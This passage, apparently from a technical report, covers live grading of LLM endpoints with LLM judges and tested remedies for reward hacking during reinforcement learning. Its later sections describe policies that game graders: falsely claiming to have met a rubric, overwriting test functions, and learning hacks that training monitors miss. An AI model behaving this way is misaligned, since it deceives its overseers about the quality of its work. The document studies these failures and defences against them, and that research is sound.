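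Redaction can also remove information the grader needs. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, examined 1,000 tutoring sessions that a platform had redacted with Presidio, a widely used tool. About 65% of the 4,648 redacted messages had lost something that was not private, often a number that looked like a phone number or a driving licence number. A grader cannot check a calculation if the result is missing. Presidio had also missed private data, mostly names, in 201 messages. Language models given instructions about mathematical text reached an F1 score of up to 0.82, compared with 0.38 for Presidio.

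### Grading without an answer key

Live requests have no answer key, so LangChain's documentation recommends grading the responses for qualities such as clarity, helpfulness, tone, safety and format. It reserves comparisons with a correct answer for tests before release.

Judges may be more lenient when they have no correct answer to compare with. In *From Text to Voice* (2026), a study of agents that call tools, judges that could not see the correct tool call gave all three models higher scores, but ranked them in broadly the same order. Judges that saw the correct call may have penalised harmless differences from it, or judges that did not see it may have missed real errors. Either way, a developer should compare live scores with earlier live scores, not with scores from tests that had an answer key.

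Some live tasks are easier to grade because the request contains everything the judge needs. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a GPT-4o judge with human annotators on summaries of 522 support cases. Both checked whether a summary covered the customer's problem, recorded what the support agent had promised, and was true to the conversation. The judge matched an expert auditor more closely than the annotators did on almost every measure, and worked about 15 times as fast. Judging whether the agent's advice was right is harder, because that can depend on facts outside the conversation.

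### How many responses to grade

Suppose 80% of an endpoint's replies are good, and its developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 77%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A common rule of thumb for the number of graded replies needed, both before and after the fall, is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the original pass rate and $d$ is the size of the fall. The 16 is roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm, the 0.84 sets the chance of detection, and the factor of 2 allows for random variation in both periods. With a perfect grader, $n$ is 16 × 0.16 / 0.0009, or about 2,800.

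A grader that accepts 95% of good replies and 20% of bad ones needs a larger sample. When the share of good replies falls from 80% to 77%, its pass rate falls only 2.25 points, from 80% to 77.75%, which raises $n$ to about 5,100. The full formula, which allows for the slightly larger variance after the fall, gives 2,940 for a grader that makes no errors and 5,160 for this one. Correcting the pass rate for the grader's errors restores the 3-point difference but does not reduce the sample needed.

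If an endpoint gets 10,000 requests a day and 5% of them are graded, collecting 5,100 grades takes about ten days. A small fault that lasts four days would be over before the developer had enough data to detect it. Grading more of the traffic shortens the wait, and it can be cheap for short replies. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a paper on monitoring with LLM judges, puts the cost of a strong judge at about $0.0016 per short item, or about $8 for 5,100. Long agent transcripts can cost a hundred times as much to grade.

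Tracking the score separately for each kind of request can also reduce the sample needed. If a topic that makes up 10% of traffic falls from 80% good to 50%, the overall figure again falls from 80% to 77%. With a perfect grader, the developer could detect the fall with about 40 replies on that topic from each period, or about 400 replies across all traffic instead of 2,800. Monitoring ten topics at once requires a stricter threshold for each, which raises the total to a little over 600. In Li's simulations, a monitor that tracked topics separately detected a mild fall in one topic that a pooled monitor never detected at the same sampling rates.

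### Repeated checks

The simplest alarm goes off when a score drops below a threshold, and products such as Langfuse offer this. But the sample-size formula assumes one comparison between two periods. Repeating the test after every new grade makes a false alarm more likely. Li simulated this with a rolling window and a 5% significance test. Although nothing had changed, the test raised an alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

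Li's alternative works like a series of fair bets. Suppose a developer starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the pass rate has fallen below its usual 80%. Each pass multiplies the stake by 0.9 and each failure multiplies it by 1.4. If the pass rate is still 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. If the developer sets an alarm at 10 and checks the stake after every reply, the total risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, however long the monitoring continues. If the pass rate has fallen to 60%, the stake typically reaches 10 after about 30 replies. The actual method also adjusts the size of each bet to the results so far.

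### Harder questions and changed judges

The average score can fall because the mix of requests has changed, even if the endpoint has not got worse. Suppose 60% of requests are easy and get good replies 90% of the time, while the other 40% are hard and get good replies 65% of the time. The overall figure is 80%. If hard requests grow to 52% of traffic, it falls to 77%, although the endpoint handles each kind as well as before. The developer can detect this by scoring easy and hard requests separately, or by recalculating the average with the old proportions. Neither method helps if requests become harder within a category.

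The judge can also change, because many developers use one hosted by another company, and an update to the judge model can alter its marks. To detect this, Li sets aside a fixed collection of answers with human labels, called anchors, and has the current judge mark them again at regular intervals. Unlike the fixed question sets used to test endpoints, anchors don't require the endpoint to answer anything again. The answers and human labels never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's marks and the labels must come from the judge.

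| What changed | Average live score | Scores within each kind of request | Judge's marks on the anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The endpoint got worse | Falls | Fall for at least one kind | Stay the same |
| Customers ask more hard questions | Falls | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| The judge became stricter | Falls | Fall | Fall |

Li tested the method on simulated streams of chat answers and summaries, with 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five items. In one test, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The anchors revealed the change in all 60 runs on chat answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and a check every 20 items, they revealed it in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

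In another test, a stricter prompt lowered the judge's marks and made the endpoint appear to get worse. The anchor alarm sometimes came after the endpoint alarm, so Li waited up to 300 more items for it. With this wait, the method correctly attributed the fall to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chat answers and all 120 on summaries. In half of these runs the endpoint had also got worse, but the method does not report this separately. A developer who learns that the judge has changed must therefore recalibrate it before trusting the live score again.

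Anchors also become dated as customers' requests change. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix uses fresh labels every week instead. Its LLM judges check short texts that tell viewers why Netflix recommends a title. Each week, people rate about 300 of these texts, with at least three raters per text. Netflix scores both the judge and the individual raters against the majority verdict. An alarm goes off if the judge's score is more than two standard deviations below the raters' average.

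This threshold adapts to the difficulty of the sample. If three raters match the majority on 90%, 88% and 86% of the bad texts, the threshold for the judge is 84%. If they match it on 90%, 88% and 80%, the threshold is about 75%. This avoids alarms caused only by texts that are hard for people too, but one careless rater can also lower the threshold enough to hide a real problem. The judges never fell below the threshold in Netflix's five-week trial, so the trial does not show how well the alarm detects a judge that has got worse.

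### Human review and new tests

LangChain's examples of automatic rules include sending every response with negative feedback, and a random 10% of all traffic, to a queue for human review. The random sample is needed to find false acceptances. Suppose the grader that accepts 95% of good replies and 20% of bad ones marks 1,000 replies, of which 800 are good. It rejects 160 bad replies and 40 good ones. It also accepts 40 bad replies, which reviewers will never see if they check only the rejected ones.

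Netflix's weekly sample includes texts that the judges passed at once, texts they passed after revision, and texts they rejected. Kong and colleagues report that reviewers repeatedly found problems that did not show up in the agreement scores. Some texts met every required criterion but were confusing. Others compared two stand-up comedy specials that shared surface features but came from very different cultural contexts. When a problem recurs, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines, which changes the standard for both raters and judges.

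LangChain recommends adding failures from live traffic to the test set, using the tests to check a fix, and then watching live traffic to confirm that the fix worked. Adding failures makes the test set harder than ordinary traffic, so its pass rate no longer estimates how well the endpoint serves customers. Developers can also train the model on failures, but they should then keep other examples of the same problem for testing, because a model may learn the training examples without learning to avoid the problem.

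### Two quality drops at Anthropic

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of periods when its models gave customers worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes faults in the systems that run the models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes changes to the software around the model in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and in two related products. In both, the company says it did not reduce quality on purpose.

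| Cause | Period | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | From 5 August 2025, with a fix from 4 September | Worse answers, often for the rest of a conversation |
| A server setting corrupted the choice of words | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
| A compiler fault sometimes removed the most probable next word | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Worse answers, with no single symptom |
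| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | A model that seemed less intelligent |
| Claude Code kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| A new instruction limited the length of messages | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Worse code |

The 2025 routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change to how servers shared the load then raised this to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Users had begun to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August. The incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on 17 September.

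Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company had relied too much on noisy evaluations. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

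An average over all traffic would also have been a poor way to find the routing fault in its early weeks. Even if every misrouted request had received a bad answer, an endpoint with 80% good answers would have seen that share fall by only 0.64 percentage points, and detecting so small a drop takes about 62,500 graded answers from each period. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would have been much easier, since fewer than 100 graded answers from each kind would usually be enough if the wrong kind gave good answers 60% of the time instead of 80%. Developers therefore need to track scores by server and software version as well as by topic.

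A simple program could catch the Thai and Chinese characters by checking every response for unexpected scripts, which takes very little compute. A judge that grades only a small sample may miss such a rare fault. Anthropic added tests for these characters to its release process. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

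Seven months later, Anthropic again had trouble confirming users' complaints. The change to the default reasoning effort was more a misjudgement than a missed fault. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays at medium effort, which the company considered a good trade-off. It reversed the change after users disagreed.

The discarded reasoning was a real bug in Claude Code, which was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but kept clearing it at every later turn. The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by staff. Engineers needed over a week to find the cause because the bug occurred only in resumed sessions and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. A live judge that marked one response at a time could easily have missed it too. A monitor would probably have had to score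 whole sessions and compare the resumed ones with the rest to find it.

The length limit passed several weeks of testing. One evaluation showed a 3% drop only later, when Anthropic removed instructions line by line and used a wider set of evaluations. Fortune (2026) reports that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that an AI executive at AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. It also promised slower rollouts for changes that might reduce intelligence, and said that more of its staff would use the same version as customers.

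In both years, users noticed the problems before Anthropic's evaluations confirmed them. But neither account describes a grader that scored customers' conversations, so the incidents are better evidence about the limits of tests and staff use than about live grading. Evidence that live grading catches real declines is also scarce. In Kong and colleagues' trial, viewers who saw the recommendation texts watched slightly more unfamiliar titles than viewers who saw no texts, but this comparison does not show what the monitoring contributed.

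### Using one grader for training and monitoring

A developer who already has a training grader may want to use it on live traffic as well. The argument against doing so has four premises:

1. Training makes outputs more common if the training grader scores them highly, including bad outputs that it wrongly accepts.
2. The model keeps producing such outputs after release.
3. The same grader makes the same errors on live traffic.
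4. The monitor reveals a problem only by giving lower scores.

If all four are true, the monitor is least likely to reveal the faults that training against its own errors introduced.

The first premise often holds, but not always. The judge in Zhou's mathematics experiment accepted a growing share of wrong answers, but the exploitation rate did not rise when Mahmoud and colleagues used a strong rubric grader. Whether the second premise holds depends on how closely customers' requests resemble the training prompts. Su's policy exploited its judge on factual questions it had not trained on, so exploitation learned in training can carry over to new requests.

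The third premise is most secure when the judge model, its instructions and the information it receives are the same in monitoring as in training. During monitoring, the judge often lacks the reference answer it had in training, so it has one less way to detect errors. The fourth premise holds for any monitor that relies on the score alone, though people who read the responses may still notice a problem.

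In the customer service example, training raised the pass rate from 72.5% to 81.5%, but the share of good replies stayed the same. The monitor would start from the higher figure on the day of release, so there would be no later fall to trigger an alarm. Anchors would not help either, because the unchanged judge would give the old answers the same marks as before. The developer would need new human labels. OpenAI's GPT-4o update had a similar weakness, since users' thumbs-up ratings counted both in the reward and in the tests before its release.

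A grader used in training can often still detect faults in the serving system, because training against it doesn't make it more likely to accept truncated answers, broken tool calls or stray Thai characters. It is less useful when a serving fault produces plausible wrong answers. If the grader now accepts half of all bad replies, a fall from 80% good replies to 77% lowers its pass rate by only 1.35 points. Detecting that change takes about 10,600 graded replies from each period, compared with 5,100 when the grader accepted 20% of bad replies.

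Another argument for using one standard is that it keeps training and monitoring consistent. Databricks recommends using the same graders in development and production for this reason. If the standards differ, a low score on live traffic might only mean that monitoring measures something that training did not reward. The argument holds when nobody has optimised the model against the grader, for example when a developer only tests and monitors an existing model. If the developer has trained the model against the grader, they can keep the criteria and change the judge that applies them. This helps only if the new judge does not share the old one's errors, and it cannot reveal anything that the criteria leave out.

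Netflix already uses its judges both to select which texts viewers see and to guide revisions. The writing model can revise a rejected text up to three times using the judge's reasons. Kong and colleagues argue that sharing the judges saves work and keeps the system's behaviour consistent. But repeated attempts also put some optimisation pressure on the judges. If every draft were bad and a judge had an independent 20% chance of accepting each one, 59% of the texts would pass within four attempts.

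Kong and colleagues also suggest using a judge as a reward model to train the writing model. The judge's pass rate would then be a less reliable sign of quality, and Netflix would depend more on the 300 texts that people rate each week.

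## Which remedies have been tested, and how well they work

Developers can try to prevent reward hacking by limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point, improving the grader, changing the rubric, or catching hacked outputs during training. Most trials of these remedies use another LLM judge to measure success, and a policy can exploit flaws in that judge too. Trials that check results against known answers provide stronger evidence. Few trials asked people to judge the final outputs.

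### Limiting the policy

With a KL penalty of 0.1 points per nat, a policy that moves 5 nats from its starting point loses 0.5 points, so the move increases its net reward only if it raises the score by more than that. The penalty applies equally to real improvement and to reward hacking.

Gradient regularisation, which Ackermann and colleagues propose as a replacement, penalises steepness instead of distance. Training maximises

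$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights, $J$ is its average score, $\nabla J$ is the gradient (how fast the score changes as the weights change), and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two peaks both reach a score of 1. Near the first, the score at a distance $x$ from the top is $1 - x^2$, and near the second it is $1 - 100x^2$. At a distance of 0.01, the gradients are 0.02 and 2. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the penalty is almost nothing on the broad peak and 0.4 on the narrow one. Training never sits exactly on a peak, so it tends to settle on the broad one, where the researchers argue that the score is more likely to be right.

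They tested this on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the judge. The judge was given the correct answer and marked each solution from 1 to 5. Without any limit, policies got undeserved high marks by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up formatting tags. The table gives the policies' accuracy on test questions, measured against the answer key.

| Policy size and reward | Before training | No limit | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
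|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, LLM judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B, LLM judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| 0.5B, exact answer check | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5B, exact answer check | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty and gradient regularisation both kept the larger policy from collapsing, and gradient regularisation did better in every row. The KL penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by 8 points when the reward was reliable. A better grader helped more than either limit, since an exact check with no limit beat the LLM judge with gradient regularisation at both policy sizes. The results for the 0.5B policy are averages over three runs.

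Gradient regularisation adds little training time. In a similar experiment, it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step took about 1% longer.

The evidence on open-ended instructions is weaker. A 3B policy won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers after gradient regularisation and 52.8% after a KL penalty. GPT-4.1-nano both judged these comparisons and supplied the preferences used to train the reward model, so the policy could have exploited errors shared by the judge and the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that gradient regularisation could encourage hacking if a grader is consistently wrong over a broad region. KL penalties can fail too, as they did in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

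Early stopping ends training before the policy gets much worse. In the rubric experiments of Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored an 8B policy trained on science rubrics, and between steps 400 and 600 the score averaged 17 points below its peak. Stopping at the peak would have avoided this loss, but finding it took a Claude evaluation every 20 steps, at 20 times the training grader's price per token. Choosing the highest of 30 noisy scores also makes the peak look slightly better than it was. Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap is a stopping signal that needs no second grader.

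### Improving the grader

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models or judges, for example by taking the average or the lowest. This helps when the graders make different mistakes. Reward models trained on the same data share errors that an ensemble cannot correct, according to *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), which cites 2024 studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues. The title of the Eisenstein study says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Zhou's panel of three LLM judges did not prevent hacking either. An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for grading, because every member has to score every rollout.

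Developers can also train the grader on known exploits, as Zhao and colleagues did with Master-RM. Master-RM's success against near-empty answers is little evidence that it would resist exploits missing from its training data. Tuning a judge's prompt on a few examples has the same weakness. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge prompt that developers tuned until it matched human labels on 80% of a 15-item subset. On the full set of 54 items, it matched 51.9%. If the 15 were among the 54, it matched the human labels on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

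Developers can also require a judge to quote the text that earns each credit. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, tried this on a policy that had learned to claim success. The policy had first imitated answers from a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximise its score. The policy then trained on science rubrics with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Asked for a derivation in statistical physics, it wrote that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric, and the judge gave it full marks.

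The researchers searched 4,096 answers from step 600 for phrases of this kind and flagged 3,082. The same judge regraded only the flagged answers, using a new prompt that allowed no credit for bare claims and required supporting quotations. The mean score for all 4,096 fell from 0.830 to 0.422. A further check removed credit where the quoted text was missing, was only a heading, or only asked for an answer, and this lowered the mean to 0.404.

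About 96% of the fall therefore came from the judge's second reading and 4% from checking its quotations. The experiment cannot show how much of the second reading's effect came from the demand for quotations, because the same prompt also forbade credit for bare claims. No human checked the new marks. The regrading took place after training, so it does not show whether a policy trained against the stricter judge would find other ways to fool it.

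The paper's main proposal is to prepare the policy for reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. The policy writes its own answer, and at each token it learns to match the probabilities of a larger model that can see the rubric. After the same reinforcement learning, the phrase search flagged only 1.7% of this policy's answers, and regrading lowered their mean score only from 0.894 to 0.889. But the search would miss a hack that used different words. In another run, the policy imitated answers that the larger model had written without being told to maximise the score. The policy then learned to write outlines that told the reader what to explain, and regrading cut its mean score from 0.677 to 0.362.

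### Changing the rubric

Rubric Dropout removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step. It scores all rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra grading.

Yang and colleagues explain the idea with a calculation in which each criterion has a 50% chance of removal and two answers are both 3 points ahead of their group. The first answer's lead comes from one criterion worth 3 points, and the second's comes from three criteria worth 1 point each. After removal, both leads average 1.5 points, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for the first and 0.87 for the second. A trick that satisfies a single criterion therefore gives a noisier training signal than a broad improvement. The researchers offer this as intuition and have not shown that it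 caused their results.

The table compares Claude's scores for the 8B policies with and without dropout.

| Training rubrics | Share of criteria removed | Claude's highest score | Claude's average score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
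| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. Even with half of the science criteria removed, Claude's score fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping at the peak, if possible, would have helped more than dropout did, although the two can be combined. Each setting had only one run, and removing 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly worse result than removing none.

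Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken dropout. If two criteria express the same requirement, removing each with 50% probability removes both only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, and Claude gave the resulting policies higher scores in both subjects at every model size.

Dropout does not fix any gaps in the rubric itself. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RubricArmor, a method meant to close them before training begins. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. A judge that cannot see the rubric confirms that the answer fails, another model revises the criteria, and a reviewer checks the revision. The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change. In one example, the original rubric required only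 that an answer name Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia passed.

The strongest test uses JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is the objectively correct one. RubricArmor raised the share of pairs that the rubric ranked correctly from 62.1% to 73.6% when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% when GLM-5.1 wrote them. Across nine sets of pairs, average accuracy was 70.1% with the original rubrics, 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults, and 77.1% with the full method, in which the attacker writes flawed answers.

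These pairs do not come from a policy trained against the rubrics, so they cannot show how well the rubrics work under optimisation. The researchers also trained three policies on 2,000 prompts, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics. But GPT-4.1 judged those comparisons and GPT-4.1-mini had supplied the training rewards, so the two may share errors. The trial did not measure reward hacking directly. One model also plays every role in the repair process, so the attacker and the quality judge may overlook the same faults. The method needs many model calls per rubric, but developers make these calls only once.

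CARE rewrites rubrics during training, in response to what the policy does. GPT-4.1 writes a reference answer for each prompt in advance, and at every step a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with it. If the policy has exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition, and any later answer that breaks the prohibition scores zero. If the judge finds no exploit, it adds or sharpens a criterion to capture the most important difference in quality between the two answers. For example, one user asked for a sports broadcast script and the policy returned Python code, which satisfied a criterion that required only "a script". CARE added a requirement that the script be a broadcast and not a program.

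Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with CARE for 300 steps and had Gemini 3 Pro compare its answers with GPT-4.1's. In three repeated runs, the model's win rate rose from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300. With a fixed rubric, the win rate peaked at about step 100 and then declined. CARE had the advantage of access to GPT-4.1's answers, but training the model to imitate those answers directly gave worse results.

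The reference answers seem essential. On InfoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, the fixed rubric led to a score of 81.2% and CARE to 83.9%. A version that only repaired exploits scored 82.9% with reference answers and 77.4% without them. Online Rubrics, an earlier method that finds new criteria by comparing answers from the current policy and a reference policy, scored 79.0%. Rewriting a rubric without a good standard of comparison can therefore give worse results than keeping the rubric fixed.

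In 200 sampled cases, human annotators agreed with 99.1% of CARE's decisions about exploits when the judge had a reference answer and 67.1% when it did not. The annotators did not judge the trained policy's answers. CARE lengthened each training step by 41%, from 318 to 449 seconds. It also needs a model that can already write a good answer to each prompt.

### Catching hacks during training

A monitor is an additional grader that looks for hacking instead of quality. Developers can penalise the rollouts it flags or drop them from training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared such interventions in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, with ten runs of Qwen3-4B for each design. In their main experiment, the policy earned 3 points for passing a coding problem's tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. It could also pass by replacing the function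 that ran the tests. Hidden tests showed which solutions were correct.

With simple penalties, most runs still ended in hacking, whether the monitor was an LLM judge or a probe (a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations). Policies often learned to write hacks that their monitor missed, and judges not used in training also missed many of them. For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors by flipping correct labels at random. These simulated monitors, with 70% or 90% accuracy, worked at least as well as the real ones, even when the real ones had been more accurate before training, because the policy can't learn to exploit random errors.

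Simple arithmetic shows how many hacks a monitor has to catch. Suppose the penalty is 3 points, all code compiles, and the monitor misses a share $m$ of hacks. A hack then earns $0.5 + 3m$ on average. If the policy solves a share $s$ of problems honestly and the monitor wrongly penalises a share $a$ of honest attempts, an honest attempt earns $0.5 + 3s - 3a$. Hacking pays better when

$$m > s - a$$

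With $s$ at 35% and both error rates at 10%, a hack earns 0.8 and an honest attempt earns 1.25. If the monitor misses 30% of hacks instead, a hack earns 1.4 and becomes the better choice. On problems that the policy never solves, hacking is the better choice if the monitor misses any hacks at all.

Easier problems should therefore reduce hacking, and they did. Without a monitor, all runs hacked when the policy could initially solve 20% of the training problems, but only 60% of runs did when it could initially solve 49%. A stronger judge also helped. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B, although the two judges had been about equally accurate before training. Larger penalties suppressed more hacking, but with a double-weight penalty that grew with the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving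 only wrong answers.

Training the monitor on known exploits worked well when new exploits matched them. The researchers built a probe from the outputs of three runs in which the model had hacked the tests. The probe suppressed hacking in seven new runs, and no hacking occurred when the researchers repeated the original three with the probe in place. Developers can use this method only after they have found the hack.

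Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to medical questions in which the patient suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. The reward gave partial credit for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. With easier questions, a lower threshold for flagging and a stronger judge, the policy agreed with wrong suggestions no more often than one trained without that loophole. Physicians' reference answers provided the standard. On a biography task, the improved judge stopped the policy from inventing facts, but the improved probe helped only slightly. All these tests used one small model and loopholes the researchers knew about in advance.

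There is little direct evidence for periodic human review, since none of these trials compared training with and without it. The best argument for it is that Liu and colleagues discovered their policy's invented rules by reading its answers. But a reviewer can easily miss a rare fault. Someone who reads 50 rollouts at a checkpoint has a 92% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 5% of the checkpoint's rollouts, but only about a 40% chance if it occurs in 1%. A reviewer may also overlook a habit, such as ChatGPT's references to goblins, that seems harmless in any one answer.

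### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it guards against | Strongest evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Moving far from the starting policy | 55.5% accuracy on GSM8K, against 1.9% without it (known answers) | Slows real learning, and did not stop hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiments |
| Early stopping | Late decline in quality | Would have avoided a 17-point fall on science questions (LLM judge) | Needs a trustworthy signal of when to stop |
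| Gradient regularisation | Narrow peaks in the score | 67.8% accuracy on GSM8K, against 55.5% with a KL penalty (known answers) | Could favour broad regions where the grader is wrong |
| Ensembles | Errors that only some graders make | Earlier studies found less hacking with several reward models | Members share errors |
| Training graders on known exploits | Repeats of those exploits | A probe prevented hacking in all three repeated runs (hidden tests) | Developers must find the exploit first |
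| Requiring quotations | Credit for unsupported claims | Mean score fell from 0.830 to 0.404 on regrading (LLM judge) | Not tested as a training reward, and its effect was not isolated |
| Distillation before reinforcement learning | Learning to claim success by imitation | Phrase search flagged 1.7% of answers, against 75.2% (keywords and LLM judge) | The search misses hacks in other words |
| Rubric Dropout | Tricks that satisfy one criterion | Up to 7 points higher late in training (LLM judge) | Quality still declines after its peak |
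| RubricArmor | Missing or vague criteria | 73.6% of answer pairs ranked correctly, against 62.1% (known answers) | One model attacks, judges and repairs |
| CARE | New exploits during training | Win rate rose throughout training in three runs (LLM judge) | Needs good reference answers and 41% more time per step |
| Monitors during training | Hacks that the monitor can recognise | Agreement with wrong diagnoses fell to the level without the loophole (physicians' answers) | Policies learn to produce hacks that the monitor misses |
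| Periodic human review | Faults that automatic graders accept | Researchers found invented refusal policies by reading answers (people) | Misses rare habits and those that look harmless in one answer |
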